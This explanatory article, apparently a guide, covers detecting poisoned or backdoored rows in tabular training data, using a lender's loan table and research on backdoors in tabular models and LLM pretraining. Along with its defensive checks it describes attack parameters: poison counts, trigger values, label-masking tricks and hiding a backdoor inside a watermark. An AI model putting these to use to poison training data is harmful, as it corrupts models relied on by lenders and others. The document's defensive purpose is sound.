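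Replacing a single row can be enough to change one chosen prediction. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested this on 30 datasets, with contexts of at most 2,400 rows. Each attack replaced a random row of the context with a mislabelled copy of the row to be misclassified. This reversed an average of 53 per cent of the targeted predictions that TabICL had originally got right, and 65 per cent for TabPFN. Three copies reversed almost all of them, while accuracy on other rows hardly changed.

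Alparslan also repeated the test with the same copies but the correct label. These copies reversed almost no predictions, so the wrong label caused the damage, not having a copy in the context. The attack also worked on some models that had to be retrained on the altered rows. It almost always reversed a random forest's predictions but hardly ever reversed those of logistic regression, a simpler model that fits one weight per feature. If the replaced rows kept their old keys, a change mask would show them clearly, because nearly all their features would have changed at once.

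Backdoors in conventionally trained models have usually needed more poisoned rows. *CatBack* tested four models on five datasets, and poisoning 1 per cent of the rows gave a success rate above 90 per cent in most cases. Its bank-marketing dataset has 11,162 rows, close to the lender's 9,700. Poisoning 1 per cent of those rows gave success rates between 84.7 and 98.5 per cent for seven of the eight combinations of model and target label, and 10 per cent for the eighth.

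Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* that altering one feature could be enough to plant a backdoor. In one test on forest data, an attack that also changed labels succeeded with about 37 poisoned rows, or 0.01 per cent of the training set, while an attack that left the labels alone needed about 121 rows to do as well. On loan data, leaving the labels alone roughly doubled the share of rows that had to be poisoned.

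The lender's case differs from all of these tests because it combines a single feature, an unremarkable value and unchanged labels. When Pleiter and colleagues left the labels alone, they used values outside the normal range. When they used common values, they altered three features and needed poisoning rates of up to 3 per cent, or 291 of the lender's rows. Forty rows might therefore be too few, although a model that can isolate a single income could still learn the connection.

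*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding one row, the fewest possible, can plant a backdoor in linear models and some neural networks, even if the attacker hasn't seen any of the other rows. For linear classifiers, the guarantee requires the added row to have large values, which must be larger for larger tables. Much smaller values worked in the paper's experiments, some of which used tabular data. The paper doesn't study whether a defender could detect the row.

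### Why a larger dataset may not help

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 250-document figure mentioned earlier, tested whether a large dataset dilutes the poison. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input.

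The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. It failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one.

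*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model. As the poisoned share *π* of the data falls, the attacker needs a stronger trigger, but the necessary strength grows more slowly if the trained model can develop its own internal detector for the trigger. The strength grows in proportion to *π*^(−1/4) with a detector and *π*^(−1/2) without one. If the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 10 times stronger with a detector and 100 times stronger without one.

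The figure of 250 is not a universal threshold. Anthropic's summary of the study notes that producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a more complex behaviour that had to survive later training on clean data. It reports a success rate of about 93 per cent when 0.1 per cent of the original training text was poisoned and the attacker had 32 attempts.

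A low percentage of altered rows does not by itself mean the data is safe. Forty altered rows in a table of ten million might be as dangerous as forty in a table of ten thousand, and would be much harder to find by reading.

### What human inspectors notice

Researchers once regarded human inspection as the last line of defence against poisoning. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption with 48 experts from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 small pictures and gave each set to three experts. One picture in ten was poisoned, with a different attack used for each set. The experts saw each picture with its label and had to decide whether it was clean.

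| What the attacker had changed | Share of poisoned pictures the experts missed |
|---|---|
| Label only | 8.3% |
| Picture and label | 10.8% |
| Picture only | more than 86% |

The experts also flagged 9.13 per cent of the clean pictures as poisoned. At that rate, someone inspecting a set with altered pictures but correct labels would flag about 82 clean pictures and at most 14 poisoned ones. Choosing 96 pictures at random would catch about 10 poisoned ones, so the experts did little better than chance.

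People in the study were good at spotting changed labels because anyone can see that a picture labelled "ship" shows a dog. Changed labels would probably be harder to spot in the lender's table, because nobody can tell from an applicant's income, age and employment type whether they repaid. Changed features would be hard to spot too, since an income of $61,777 is ordinary. The study covered only one collection of images, so these points about tables are reasonable expectations, not findings.

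Inspection becomes much easier when the reviewer has an earlier version, because the rescaling check leaves only 40 rows to inspect instead of 9,700.

### Testing whether the altered rows share a label

A backdoor has to connect a signal with a label, so the reviewer should first check whether the altered rows have one label more often than chance would explain.

In the lender's table, 80 per cent of the rows have the label "repaid". If someone had chosen 40 rows without regard to the label, the probability that all 40 would be repaid is

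0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 0.00013, or about 1 in 7,500.

This calculation treats each row as a separate draw. If no row can be picked twice, the probability is about 1 in 7,700, so chance is a poor explanation either way.

The test is much weaker for smaller edits, especially when the label in question is common:

| Altered rows | Chance that all are "repaid" | Chance that all are "defaulted" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
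| 5 | 33% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.00001% |
| 20 | 1.2% | negligible |
| 40 | 0.013% | negligible |

This helps an attacker who wants loans approved, because "repaid" is the common label. Ten altered rows all labeled "repaid" would not stand out, yet ten were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Nassiri and colleagues. The test is useless for the single row used by Peinemann and colleagues.

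The altered rows can be informative even if they don't all have the same label. If 40 rows were chosen without regard to the label, the reviewer should expect 32 repaid loans and would see 37 or more only about 3 per cent of the time.

An attacker could make the repayment rate of the altered rows look normal by giving 10 defaulted loans the same income. The 50 altered rows would then be 80 per cent repaid, like the whole table. But an income of 61.777 would no longer predict repayment any better than average, so the model would learn nothing from it. If the attacker gave the extra 10 rows other incomes instead, the overall rate would still be 80 per cent, but 61.777 would still predict repayment. The reviewer should therefore run the test on each group of rows that share a new value, as well as on all the altered rows together.

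The reviewer should also use the labels in the new version. *CatBack* describes an attacker who selects rows at random and gives them all the target label. The old labels of those rows would look like a fair sample of the labels in the table, while the new ones would all be the same.

Another common mistake is to compare the altered rows with the wrong group. If all 40 belonged to a branch where 95 per cent of borrowers repay, the chance that all 40 loans were repaid would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 1 in 8. The right comparison is with rows that the same person or script could have altered, which may be a small part of the table.

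A figure of 1 in 7,500, if correct, is strong evidence against a selection unrelated to the label. It isn't the probability that the edit was innocent, because an honest process may also select by label. A repair script would do so if it ran only on fully repaid accounts. Suppose one partial edit in 1,000 is malicious, malicious edits always affect a single label, and 5 per cent of honest ones do too. Out of 1,000 edits, about 50 honest ones and one malicious one would fail the test. A failure would therefore raise the probability of tampering from 0.1 per cent to only about 2 per cent.

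### Looking for other signs

A shared new value is suspicious because 40 legitimate corrections would normally produce nearly 40 different incomes. But its absence proves little, because an attack can change many rows without giving them the same value. In *CatBack*, the attacker adds the same amounts to every poisoned row, so the new values vary with the old ones and stay within each column's normal range. The reviewer should then look at the gap between the expected and actual values, which will be the same in many rows.

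Changes are more suspicious if one editor made them or if they were all made at once, and only the logs record who made each change and when. If a single account changed all 40 incomes within a minute, and no scheduled job was running, somebody should ask the account's owner why. Edits by many people over several months are more likely to be routine corrections, although a patient attacker could spread the edits out.

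These signs often have a common cause, so a reviewer can't simply multiply their probabilities. Suppose each of the three appears in 1 in 20 honest edits. If they were independent, all three would appear together in 1 in 8,000. But one run of a repair script can give every changed row the same value, editor and edit time. If the signs always appeared together, the correct figure would be 1 in 20.

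A reviewer can also create a false alarm by testing for one sign of tampering after another until something looks odd. Any 40 rows will have something unusual in common, such as too many applicants who are from one branch, are aged 41 or have even applicant numbers. Testing many branches for selective deletions carries the same risk.

The simplest protection is to write down the tests before looking at the altered rows. With 50 tests, the reviewer can divide the 5 per cent threshold by 50 to get 0.1 per cent. The lender's result of 0.013 per cent would still fall below that.

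A reviewer who has no pattern in mind beforehand can look for one in 20 of the altered rows, chosen at random, and test it on the remaining 20. If those are all repaid as well, a selection unrelated to the label would produce that result with a probability of about 1 in 87. That is much weaker evidence than 1 in 7,500, but the reviewer's search for patterns hasn't inflated it.

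## Legitimate edits that touch only some rows

People routinely fill gaps, cap extreme values, correct labels, convert units and redact names, and each of these legitimate edits can leave most of a column unchanged.

*Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* (Singer, Vintilescu and colleagues, 2026) describes several such edits to the routine hospital records of 80 patients. The researchers treated laboratory results of "0" as missing, because zero was a placeholder for an unavailable result. Some glucose values seemed to be in mmol/L without the decimal point, so that 45 stood for 4.5. The researchers multiplied these by 1.8 to convert them to mg/dL, which changed 45 to 81. They also multiplied implausibly low potassium values by 10. They set the rules in advance, flagged each value that needed converting, and repeated the main analyses without those records.

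Mixed units are a common reason for such repairs. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (2026) notes that missing or inconsistent units have affected as much as 14 per cent of laboratory records in some systems. *Automatic detection and resolution of measurement-unit conflicts in aggregated data* (2014) describes a table of 536 heart patients that lists one patient's height as 1.82 and another's as 179, without units. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD* reports that creatinine, a measure of kidney function, was recorded in up to six units, which the researchers had to convert source by source.

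### Few changed cells or few eligible rows

Suppose that the lender's team caps incomes at $150,000, and that 90 applicants earn more than that. The change mask for this step marks 90 incomes and leaves 9,610 unmarked, so it looks like the mask of a partial edit. But capping is a column-wide change, because one function gives every new value:

new income = min(old income, 150,000).

The team applied this function to all 9,700 rows, and most incomes simply came out the same.

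Fixing one branch's units is a legitimate partial edit. Suppose a branch with 600 loans entered monthly incomes instead of annual ones, and the team multiplied them by 12. An entry of 4,000 at that branch becomes 48,000, while the same entry at any other branch stays at 4,000. The edit is partial because no function of the old income alone can give both results, so the rule must also use the branch.

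To tell the two situations apart, the reviewer can look for rows that had the same value before the edit but now have different ones. If there are any, the old value alone can't explain the change. If there are none, the reviewer should check where the changed values lie. A cap changes every income above the limit and none below it. If the 90 changed incomes were scattered among thousands of similar incomes that stayed the same, only a long lookup list could reproduce the changes.

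Other repairs can fall on either side of this line:

- **Missing values.** Replacing every missing age with the column's median is a column-wide change. Using the median for each employment type requires a second column.
- **Names.** A script that removes every name on a fixed list from a column of notes applies one function to the old text. The reviewer can run it again on the old version and compare the results. Redactions that a person made by hand may not follow any rule that a program can repeat.
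- **Labels.** A clerk may change "defaulted" to "repaid" because a bank statement shows the final payment. The evidence is in the statement, so no rule based on the table will explain the correction.

Capping and filling also give many rows the same new value, one of the suspicious signs in the lender's 40 altered incomes. But a cap affects every row above the limit, and median filling affects every row with a gap. Applicant 2977's old income of $35,900 was neither extreme nor missing, and the team rescaled thousands of similar incomes without changing them in any other way.

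### A ladder of explanations

A reviewer can try explanations for a column in order of simplicity:

1. **No change.** The new value equals the old one.
2. **One function of the old value.** The same function applies to every row.
3. **One function within a group.** A short condition on recorded columns, such as "branch 7", defines the group.
4. **No short explanation.** The cells that reach this point are the residual cells.

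The order matters because each of the first three steps allows everything the previous one did, so a reviewer who started with conditions might find a complicated explanation for a simple change.

Suppose that the team corrected the monthly incomes in the same version in which it divided all incomes by 1,000, and that none of the 40 altered rows belongs to the affected branch. The ladder then gives this result for income:

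| Explanation | Rows it explains | Rows left |
|---|---|---|
| New income = old income | 0 | 9,700 |
| New income = old income / 1,000 | 9,060 | 640 |
| At branch 7, new income = 12 × old income / 1,000 | 600 | 40 |
| No short explanation | – | 40 |

The robust column fit still finds the factor of 0.001. Among the 640 rows that don't follow it, 600 have a ratio of exactly 0.012. These 600 are all the rows from branch 7. If the team had converted only 560 of the branch's 600 incomes, someone would have to explain why it left out the other 40.

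The last 40 rows still need the label test and the other checks for tampering, although hand corrections also end up among such rows. A short explanation doesn't prove that an edit is harmless. An insider could apply a simple rule, such as cutting every recorded income at one branch by 20 per cent, and a model might then learn that low earners at that branch repay more reliably than they really do.

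### Why a longer condition proves less

A condition with more clauses can single out a smaller group of rows. If the lender has 50 branches, four employment types and applicants of 50 different ages, there are 10,000 combinations, which is more than the number of rows. "Retired, aged 67, at branch 12" may describe one person. Forty such conditions joined with "or" could explain almost any 40 edits, but they would amount to a list of the edited rows.

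Information theory gives a way to measure this. Picking out an arbitrary set of 40 rows from 9,700 takes

log₂ C(9,700, 40) ≈ 370 bits,

where C(9,700, 40) is the number of possible sets. Naming one of 50 branches takes fewer than 6 bits. If that is enough to identify 600 edited rows, the reviewer has found a real pattern. A condition that takes hundreds of bits to identify 40 rows has merely copied out the list.

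It is especially easy to find an innocent explanation for a small edit. Identifying a single row takes about 13.2 bits, and specifying one of the 10,000 combinations of values in the three columns takes about 13.3. A condition on all three columns is therefore not useful evidence of why somebody edited that row.

The same difficulty affects the definition of a version. Frenk and Shraga note that earlier research assumed two tables were versions of each other without defining the term. They define a version as any table that a sequence of permitted transformations can produce from the original. This definition is only as strict as the list of permitted transformations, so if the list allows conditions of any length, every tampered table qualifies as a version.

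### Recovering conditional rules with ChARLES

Searching for conditions by hand is slow when a table has many columns. He, Meliou and Fariha (2024), in *ChARLES*, present software that looks for them by comparing two snapshots of a database. The difficulty is that the software needs to know the groups to find each group's rule, but it needs to know the rules to find the groups. ChARLES deals with this as follows:

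1. Fit one regression line to the whole column, for example predicting this year's bonus from last year's.
2. Measure how far each row lies from the line, and use these distances to divide the rows into groups. The grouping method is k-means clustering, which puts similar values together. Recorded columns, such as education, supply the conditions that describe the groups.
3. Fit a separate line within each group.
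4. Repeat this with different combinations of columns, then score and rank the results.

Each result, called a change summary, receives the score

*α* × accuracy + (1 − *α*) × interpretability,

where *α* is 0.5 unless the user changes it. Accuracy is higher when the new values predicted by the rules are closer to the actual ones. Interpretability is higher for summaries with fewer rules, shorter conditions, larger groups and rounder numbers. A rise of 5 per cent, for instance, scores better than one of 2.479 per cent.

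He and colleagues illustrate the method with nine invented employees, whose bonuses had all been 10 per cent of salary. A year later, seven bonuses had risen by different amounts. The top-ranked summary, with a score of 89 per cent, recovered the company's policy:

| Group | New bonus | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| PhD | 1.05 × old bonus + $1,000 | 3 |
| Master's, at least 3 years' service | 1.04 × old bonus + $800 | 3 |
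| Master's, under 3 years' service | 1.03 × old bonus + $400 | 1 |
| Bachelor's | unchanged | 2 |

The example also shows that a detailed summary may prove little. The third rule has two constants but covers one employee, so many other pairs of constants would fit equally well. In the second group, two of the three employees have identical bonuses, which leaves only two distinct points, and a straight line can always pass through two points. Only the PhD rule covers enough different values that it could have failed to fit them.

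He and colleagues describe ChARLES as a proof of concept and don't measure how often it recovers the true reason for a change. They acknowledge that its summary may not match the real explanation, for instance when the cause lies outside the data. ChARLES assumes that both snapshots contain the same rows and that only numbers have changed, so the lender would have to set aside its deleted duplicates first.

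A high score wouldn't rule out tampering. If all 40 altered incomes were as far from their expected values as applicant 2977's, the average error across the table would be only about $107. A summary that ignored the 40 rows would look very accurate, and adding a rule for such a small group would make the summary less interpretable. The reviewer should use the best summary to predict every new value, then list the rows that don't fit.

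### Inferring transformations with Explain-Da-V

ChARLES handles changed numbers, but new versions of a dataset often also have new columns, converted text or missing rows. Explain-Da-V, from *Explaining Dataset Changes for Semantic Data Versioning with Explain-Da-V (Technical Report)* (Shraga and Miller, 2023), covers all of these. It treats modifying a column as removing and replacing it.

For each new column, the software first looks for old columns that could have produced it. An old column is a candidate if rows that agree on the old value always agree on the new one. The software then chooses a method to suit the type of data:

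- For numbers, it fits a regression, with extra inputs such as squares, ratios, logarithms and column totals.
- For categories, it builds a decision tree.
- For text, it searches through sequences of operations, such as splitting a string and discarding part of it.

The software scores each explanation by validity, the share of new values that the explanation reproduces exactly. It picks the explanation with the highest score, or the simplest one if there is a tie. For deleted rows, it checks for missing values, duplicates and outliers before looking for a condition that covers the rest. It labels changes it can't explain "idiopathic", which corresponds to the bottom of the ladder.

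Shraga and Miller made 1,702 changes to five public tables to create 342 versions, then tested the software on them. They also held back a fifth of each table and applied the same changes to it, to see whether each explanation would work on other rows.

| Table | Validity | Validity on held-back rows | Validity of best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Basketball players | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
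| Wines | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Irises | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Titanic passengers | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.37 |

Part of this lead comes from the choice of tables, because the competing methods handled numeric data poorly and four of the five columns in the iris table are numeric. On an existing collection of real data-preparation scripts, Explain-Da-V scored 0.82 and its best competitor scored 0.78.

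Its failures matter more to someone looking for tampering. The software couldn't combine the operations needed to reproduce a new column that counted each film's genres, so it offered a decision tree that used the film's rating instead and got 65 per cent of the values right. In the basketball table, a new column marked players with a "double-double", meaning at least ten in two statistical categories, such as points and assists. The software's rule was "more than 10 assists". This worked, even on the held-back rows, because every player in the table with more than 10 assists also had more than 10 points, but it wasn't the real rule. Shraga and Miller say that such software cannot recover the intent of the person who made a change.

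Explain-Da-V also fits its regressions by minimising squared errors, so altered incomes would distort its results more than those of the robust column fit.

Esmailoghli and Weidlich (2025), in *The Past Still Matters*, make four broader criticisms of Explain-Da-V. It trains models for each comparison, which they argue is too slow for collections with huge numbers of tables. Users must specify which tables are versions of each other. It misses changes in what a column means. It also explains each pair of versions separately, although one person's edit may depend on another's. Their paper proposes a different system and doesn't test these claims.

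The first two criticisms hardly affect the lender, which has two known versions of one small table, but the other two do apply. If the lender started recording income after tax instead of before, a regression might find a simple formula without revealing that the column now measures something else. Comparing only the first and last versions would also merge successive edits by different people.

### Watermarks that have no visible rule

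Some honest edits are meant to be impossible to explain from the data. A company that sells a table may want to prove later that somebody copied it, so it hides a watermark, a pattern of small changes that only the owner can recognise. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *TabularMark*, do this as follows:

1. Secretly choose some cells, called key cells.
2. For each key cell, use a secret random number to divide the range of possible changes into many small intervals, half of them "green" and half "red".
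3. Change the cell by a random amount from a green interval.

To check a suspected copy, the owner compares its key cells with the original values and counts how many differences are green. In an unrelated table, about half would be. With *n* key cells, of which *g* are green, the test statistic is

*z* = 2(*g* − *n*/2) / √*n*,

and the owner concludes that the watermark is present if *z* is at least 1.96. If all 300 key cells are green, *z* is 17.3. With 30 green cells out of 50, it is only 1.41.

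The changes reduce model performance only slightly. On a table of Boston house prices with 50 key cells, a model's mean squared error rose from 24.8 to 25.6. On a forest table with more than half a million rows, the reported scores for three types of forest fell by at most 0.003.

In a change mask, however, the watermark looks like tampering. Zheng and colleagues put it in the column the model predicts, so a reviewer would see scattered label changes with no apparent rule. In a categorical column, the method randomly divides the categories into green and red, then replaces the value in each marked row with a green one. The lender's outcome column has only two categories, so about half of the marked rows would get the wrong outcome.

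The owner can explain these changes by sharing the secret key with the reviewer and showing that every changed cell is a key cell and every change is green. A changed cell that isn't a key cell remains unexplained. Even if every change matches, a dishonest insider could have hidden a backdoor, because whoever adds the watermark chooses the key cells and can pick from half of all possible changes. Having someone else generate the key cells and new values would remove most of that freedom.

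### Conditions that use the label

A condition that uses the label deserves extra scrutiny even if it is short. If a rule changes incomes only where the outcome is "repaid", the new incomes can carry information about the outcome that the old ones didn't, which a function of the old income alone can't add. The rule also can't work on new applicants, whose outcomes are still unknown, so the model will learn from a signal that is normally absent when it is in use. The same concern applies to conditions on columns that stand in for the label, such as the date an account closed after full repayment.

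Honest researchers can create such a signal by accident. A 2020 study reported that 32 types of cancer had distinctive microbes, which machine-learning models could use to tell the cancers apart. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) compared the study's raw microbe counts with the normalised values used for training. Normalisation adjusts data for differences between laboratories and batches. For one virus, all 79 tumour samples from a rare adrenal cancer had a raw count of zero, as did nearly every other sample in the study. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. Normalisation had turned the same raw count into different values, and cancer type was the shortest condition that explained the difference.

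Gihawi and colleagues then selected 66 microbes and 12,803 tumour samples for which every raw count was zero, and trained models on the normalised values. The typical model recognised 94 per cent of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90 per cent of the others, even though the raw data contained no information. The researchers couldn't determine which step of the normalisation had gone wrong. The journal has since retracted the study, and *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (2026) lists the normalisation among the flaws that led to this. By then, at least a dozen other studies had used the retracted study's data, according to *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (2024).

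An even smaller inconsistency undermined Edge-IIoTset, a widely used dataset for training software to detect attacks on industrial devices. Galal (2026) explains in *Provenance, Not Behaviour* that the dataset's creators processed normal and attack traffic separately. When a packet lacked a certain field, one process wrote "0" and the other wrote "0.0". Researchers who follow the dataset's instructions treat seven of the affected columns as categories, so "0" and "0.0" become different values.

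Galal counted the share of rows whose value in a column occurred with only one label. For four of the seven columns, it was 100 per cent, both in the smaller version of the dataset, with 157,800 rows, and in the larger one, with 2,219,201. A model could therefore identify every attack from the spelling of a missing value. This table shows the accuracy of five models on the smaller version, before and after Galal corrected the data:

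| Model | Original instructions | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random forest | 100% | 96.6% |
| Neural network | 99.998% | 91.0% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 89.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 100% | 87.4% |

Always answering "attack" would score 84.6 per cent, so the weakest model had learned very little about real attacks. Galal also removed duplicates and simplified some text columns without testing each correction separately, but argues that the spellings account for most of the drop.

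Other ways of encoding the categories didn't help, because they all kept the two spellings separate. Galal suggests three reasons why nobody had reported the problem in four years. Standard software for loading tables reads "0" and "0.0" as the same number, which hides the difference from anyone inspecting the columns. Near-perfect results gave researchers no reason to look for a fault. The instructions also came from the dataset's creators.

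The accident could do as much harm as a backdoor. A live system would process all traffic the same way, so every missing field would have the same spelling. If that spelling were "0", a model that relied on it could classify every attack as normal traffic. The lender would face the same danger if it took repaid loans from one database and defaulted loans from another, and the two recorded a missing age differently. Galal's remedy is to convert every spelling of a missing value to a single marker before encoding. When Galal rebuilt the dataset this way from the original recordings, none of the seven columns separated more than 2.9 per cent of the rows.

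## Stating the expected changes in advance and checking them

Explaining an edit after the fact is partly guesswork, because a search that allows long enough conditions can find a rule that makes almost any set of altered rows look legitimate. The lender's data team could have avoided much of this guesswork by writing down its planned changes before editing the table. This document, called the target pattern, lists the rows that may disappear, the columns that may change and by what rule, and everything that must stay the same.

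NSA guidance quotes a similar definition from US intelligence agencies, in which the integrity of data in transit is the degree to which the data has "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly". Applying this definition requires knowing which changes to expect.

### A target pattern for the loan table

The lender's version might look like this:

| Part of the table | Declared change |
|---|---|
| Rows | Delete any row that matches a lower-numbered row in all five other columns. This should remove 300 rows, 240 repaid and 60 defaulted. Add none. |
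| Applicant number | None |
| Income | Divide by 1,000 and keep three decimal places |
| Age | None |
| Employment type | salaried = 0, self-employed = 1, retired = 2, unemployed = 3 |
| Branch | None |
| Outcome | None |
| Anything else | None |

The team can count the duplicates before deleting them, so the pattern can include the exact number. The last line covers changes that nobody thought to mention, such as an extra column.

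The team has to finish the document before the work starts, because someone who writes it after seeing the result can add a line that covers the 40 altered incomes. If the team never wrote one, a reviewer can try to infer the usual changes from past versions.

### Replaying the declared operations

To check the new version, the reviewer carries out the declared operations again and compares the results:

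1. Take the saved old version and confirm that its hash matches the recorded one.
2. Apply the declared operations to it. The result is the expected version, *E*.
3. Match *E* with the version received, *D*′, by applicant number, and list any row or column that appears in only one of them.
4. Compare the remaining cells and list those that disagree.

For a numeric column *c* with tolerance *τ*, the residual cells are those for which

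|*E*(*k*, *c*) − *D*′(*k*, *c*)| > *τ*,

where *k* is the applicant number. In columns of codes or labels, any difference counts.

The lender's expected version has 9,700 rows, with the same applicant numbers as the version received. The cells compare as follows:

| Column | Cells that agree | Residual cells |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 9,660 | 40 |
| Age | 9,700 | 0 |
| Employment type | 9,700 | 0 |
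| Branch | 9,700 | 0 |
| Outcome | 9,700 | 0 |

The declared operations account for every change except the 40 altered incomes.

The reviewer should write the replay code from the declaration instead of running the team's own script. If someone hid the 40 edits in that script, rerunning it would produce the same 40 wrong incomes, and the two tables would match.

Fitting a rule to the income column finds the same 40 cells without a declaration, but the rule comes from the data, so it can be wrong if most rows are wrong. For example, a cross-tabulation misses a swap of the codes for "repaid" and "defaulted" throughout the table. A replay flags all 9,700 labels because the target pattern allows no change to the outcome column. The replay would also expose somebody who merged salaried and unemployed applicants, or who deleted 300 defaults at one branch instead of the duplicates.

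A replay can also flag far more cells than anyone edited. In the earlier example of min–max scaling with one inflated income, a replay from the unaltered old version would differ from the received table in nearly every row, whereas a straight-line fit would flag only the inflated row. A reviewer who finds residual cells throughout a column should therefore try the fit next.

If a table is too large to replay in full, the reviewer can replay a random sample of rows. One altered row in the sample is enough to reveal a problem, because the reviewer can compare every value received with an expected value. For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 40 altered rows, the reviewer would need to replay about 700 of the lender's 9,700 rows, or about 7 per cent. The percentage would be much the same for 40 altered rows in a table of ten million.

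### Why an honest replay may not match

Some operations are harder to repeat than dividing by 1,000. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) calls an operation "localized" if it needs only the input rows that a given output row came from, and "contextual" if it needs the whole input table, as filling a gap with the column's mean does.

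The declaration should state which rows a mean is calculated from. Suppose the lender's team also fills 100 missing ages with the mean. The other 9,900 rows have a mean age of 44, and they include the 300 duplicates, whose mean age is 50. The team will fill the gaps with 44 if it calculates the mean before removing the duplicates, and with 43.81 if it does so afterwards. A reviewer who guesses the wrong order will find every filled age off by 0.19. The software that Belhajjame and colleagues wrote saves the input table of every contextual operation so that it can recompute the result later.

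**Random choices.** A team might balance its labels by adding random copies of defaulted loans. The lender has 7,760 repaid loans and 1,940 defaults, so it would need 5,820 copies. Computers generate random choices from a starting number called a seed, and a reviewer who has the seed can normally reproduce the choices by using the same software and row order. Without the seed, the reviewer can check only that each added row copies a genuine default and that no loan has far too many copies. The average would be three copies per loan, so a loan with 20 would need explaining. Someone could also try many seeds and keep the one whose choices suited them, which is a reason to fix the seed in the declaration.

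Dividing a number by 1,000 instead of multiplying it by 0.001 can change the result in about the sixteenth digit, which hardly matters. Different rules for rounding halves can matter more. To one decimal place, 48.25 becomes 48.3 under the rule taught in most schools and 48.2 under the rule that many programs use, which rounds halves to the nearest even digit.

A software update can change a default setting or stop an old program from running. Belhajjame and colleagues could not run MLInspect, an earlier tool for tracking data preparation, on Python 3.13.2. A team that expects someone to rerun its work in five years should save the software along with the data.

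The reviewer should set a tolerance for the remaining differences in each column. It should be zero for applicant numbers, labels and category codes. For a calculated column, the reviewer can run the declared operations several times on the old version, on different machines if the team used more than one, and use the largest difference between runs as the tolerance. The reviewer should set the tolerances before looking at the version received, because afterwards it is tempting to widen one until it covers the unexplained differences.

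If the lender allowed a gap of 0.5 to cover rounding to the nearest thousand dollars, somebody could change 35.9 to 35.777 and give other repaid loans the same .777 ending without being noticed. It is better to declare the rounding rule and replay it exactly. Where that isn't possible, the reviewer can test whether the small gaps are related to the outcome, because rounding errors shouldn't be.

### Signed versions and append-only logs

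An intruder who can rewrite the old version or the declaration can make the residual cells disappear. Suppose the intruder changes applicant 2977's income to $61,777 in the saved copy of the old table. The replay will then produce 61.777, and the cell will no longer show up as a residual.

A digital signature protects a file's hash by tying it to a private key that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. NSA guidance recommends that organisations sign the original data and that whoever revises it signs the revision. It also recommends an append-only log of changes, where people can add entries but not remove them, so that no single person or organisation can alter the data undetectably. When someone permanently changes a record, the new value should go in as a new entry with a note of the change. The system should verify the database's certificate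 before each training run. If the check fails, the guidance is to abort the training and audit the whole database.

An earlier design from Microsoft adds links between versions. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane propose a signed "manifest" for each dataset, containing hashes of the data and labels. When a dataset is made from others, a "transformation manifest" points back to their manifests. The training software also gets a manifest, because an attacker can tamper with software as well as data.

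The design also includes a public ledger that preserves the order in which people publish their manifests. Stokes and colleagues point out that a signature alone can't prove when somebody signed, because the signer may have set the clock on their own computer. This order is essential for a target pattern. If the lender enters the declaration in the ledger before the new table, nobody can later claim that an explanation written after the table was published had been the plan.

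### Recording each step automatically

Signatures on finished tables don't show what happened between them. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system that records each operation as it runs:

1. Software hashes every dataset or model that enters or leaves a processing step.
2. The step runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other programs on the machine can't read or alter.
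3. When the step ends, the software signs a record of what ran, together with the hashes of the inputs and outputs.
4. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, which makes a chain from the finished model back to the raw data.
5. An append-only Merkle tree stores the records, along with "golden values", the hashes of versions known to be good.

Whoever checks the chain sets expectations in advance, then checks the signatures, the hashes, the operations, and finally the history as far back as their policy requires. In the lender's case, the hash of the replayed table could serve as the golden value. A match would prove that there are no residual cells, but even a harmless difference in the sixteenth digit would cause a mismatch.

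The guarantee depends on trust in the hardware, the people who run the log and those who do the checking. Spoczynski and colleagues also acknowledge that hardware support for checking graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, is still limited.

Another kind of record shows which old rows each new row came from. For an operation with one input table, Belhajjame and colleagues store this as a grid of ones and zeros, with a 1 where new row *o* came from old row *i*. If the team removes duplicates, the 300 deleted rows have no 1s. If it rescales a column, each new row links only to its own old version. Except for contextual operations, the reviewer can use the grid to replay a few chosen rows without processing the whole table. But the record would be the same whether or not someone had altered the 40 incomes, because applicant 2977's new row would still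 come from applicant 2977's old one.

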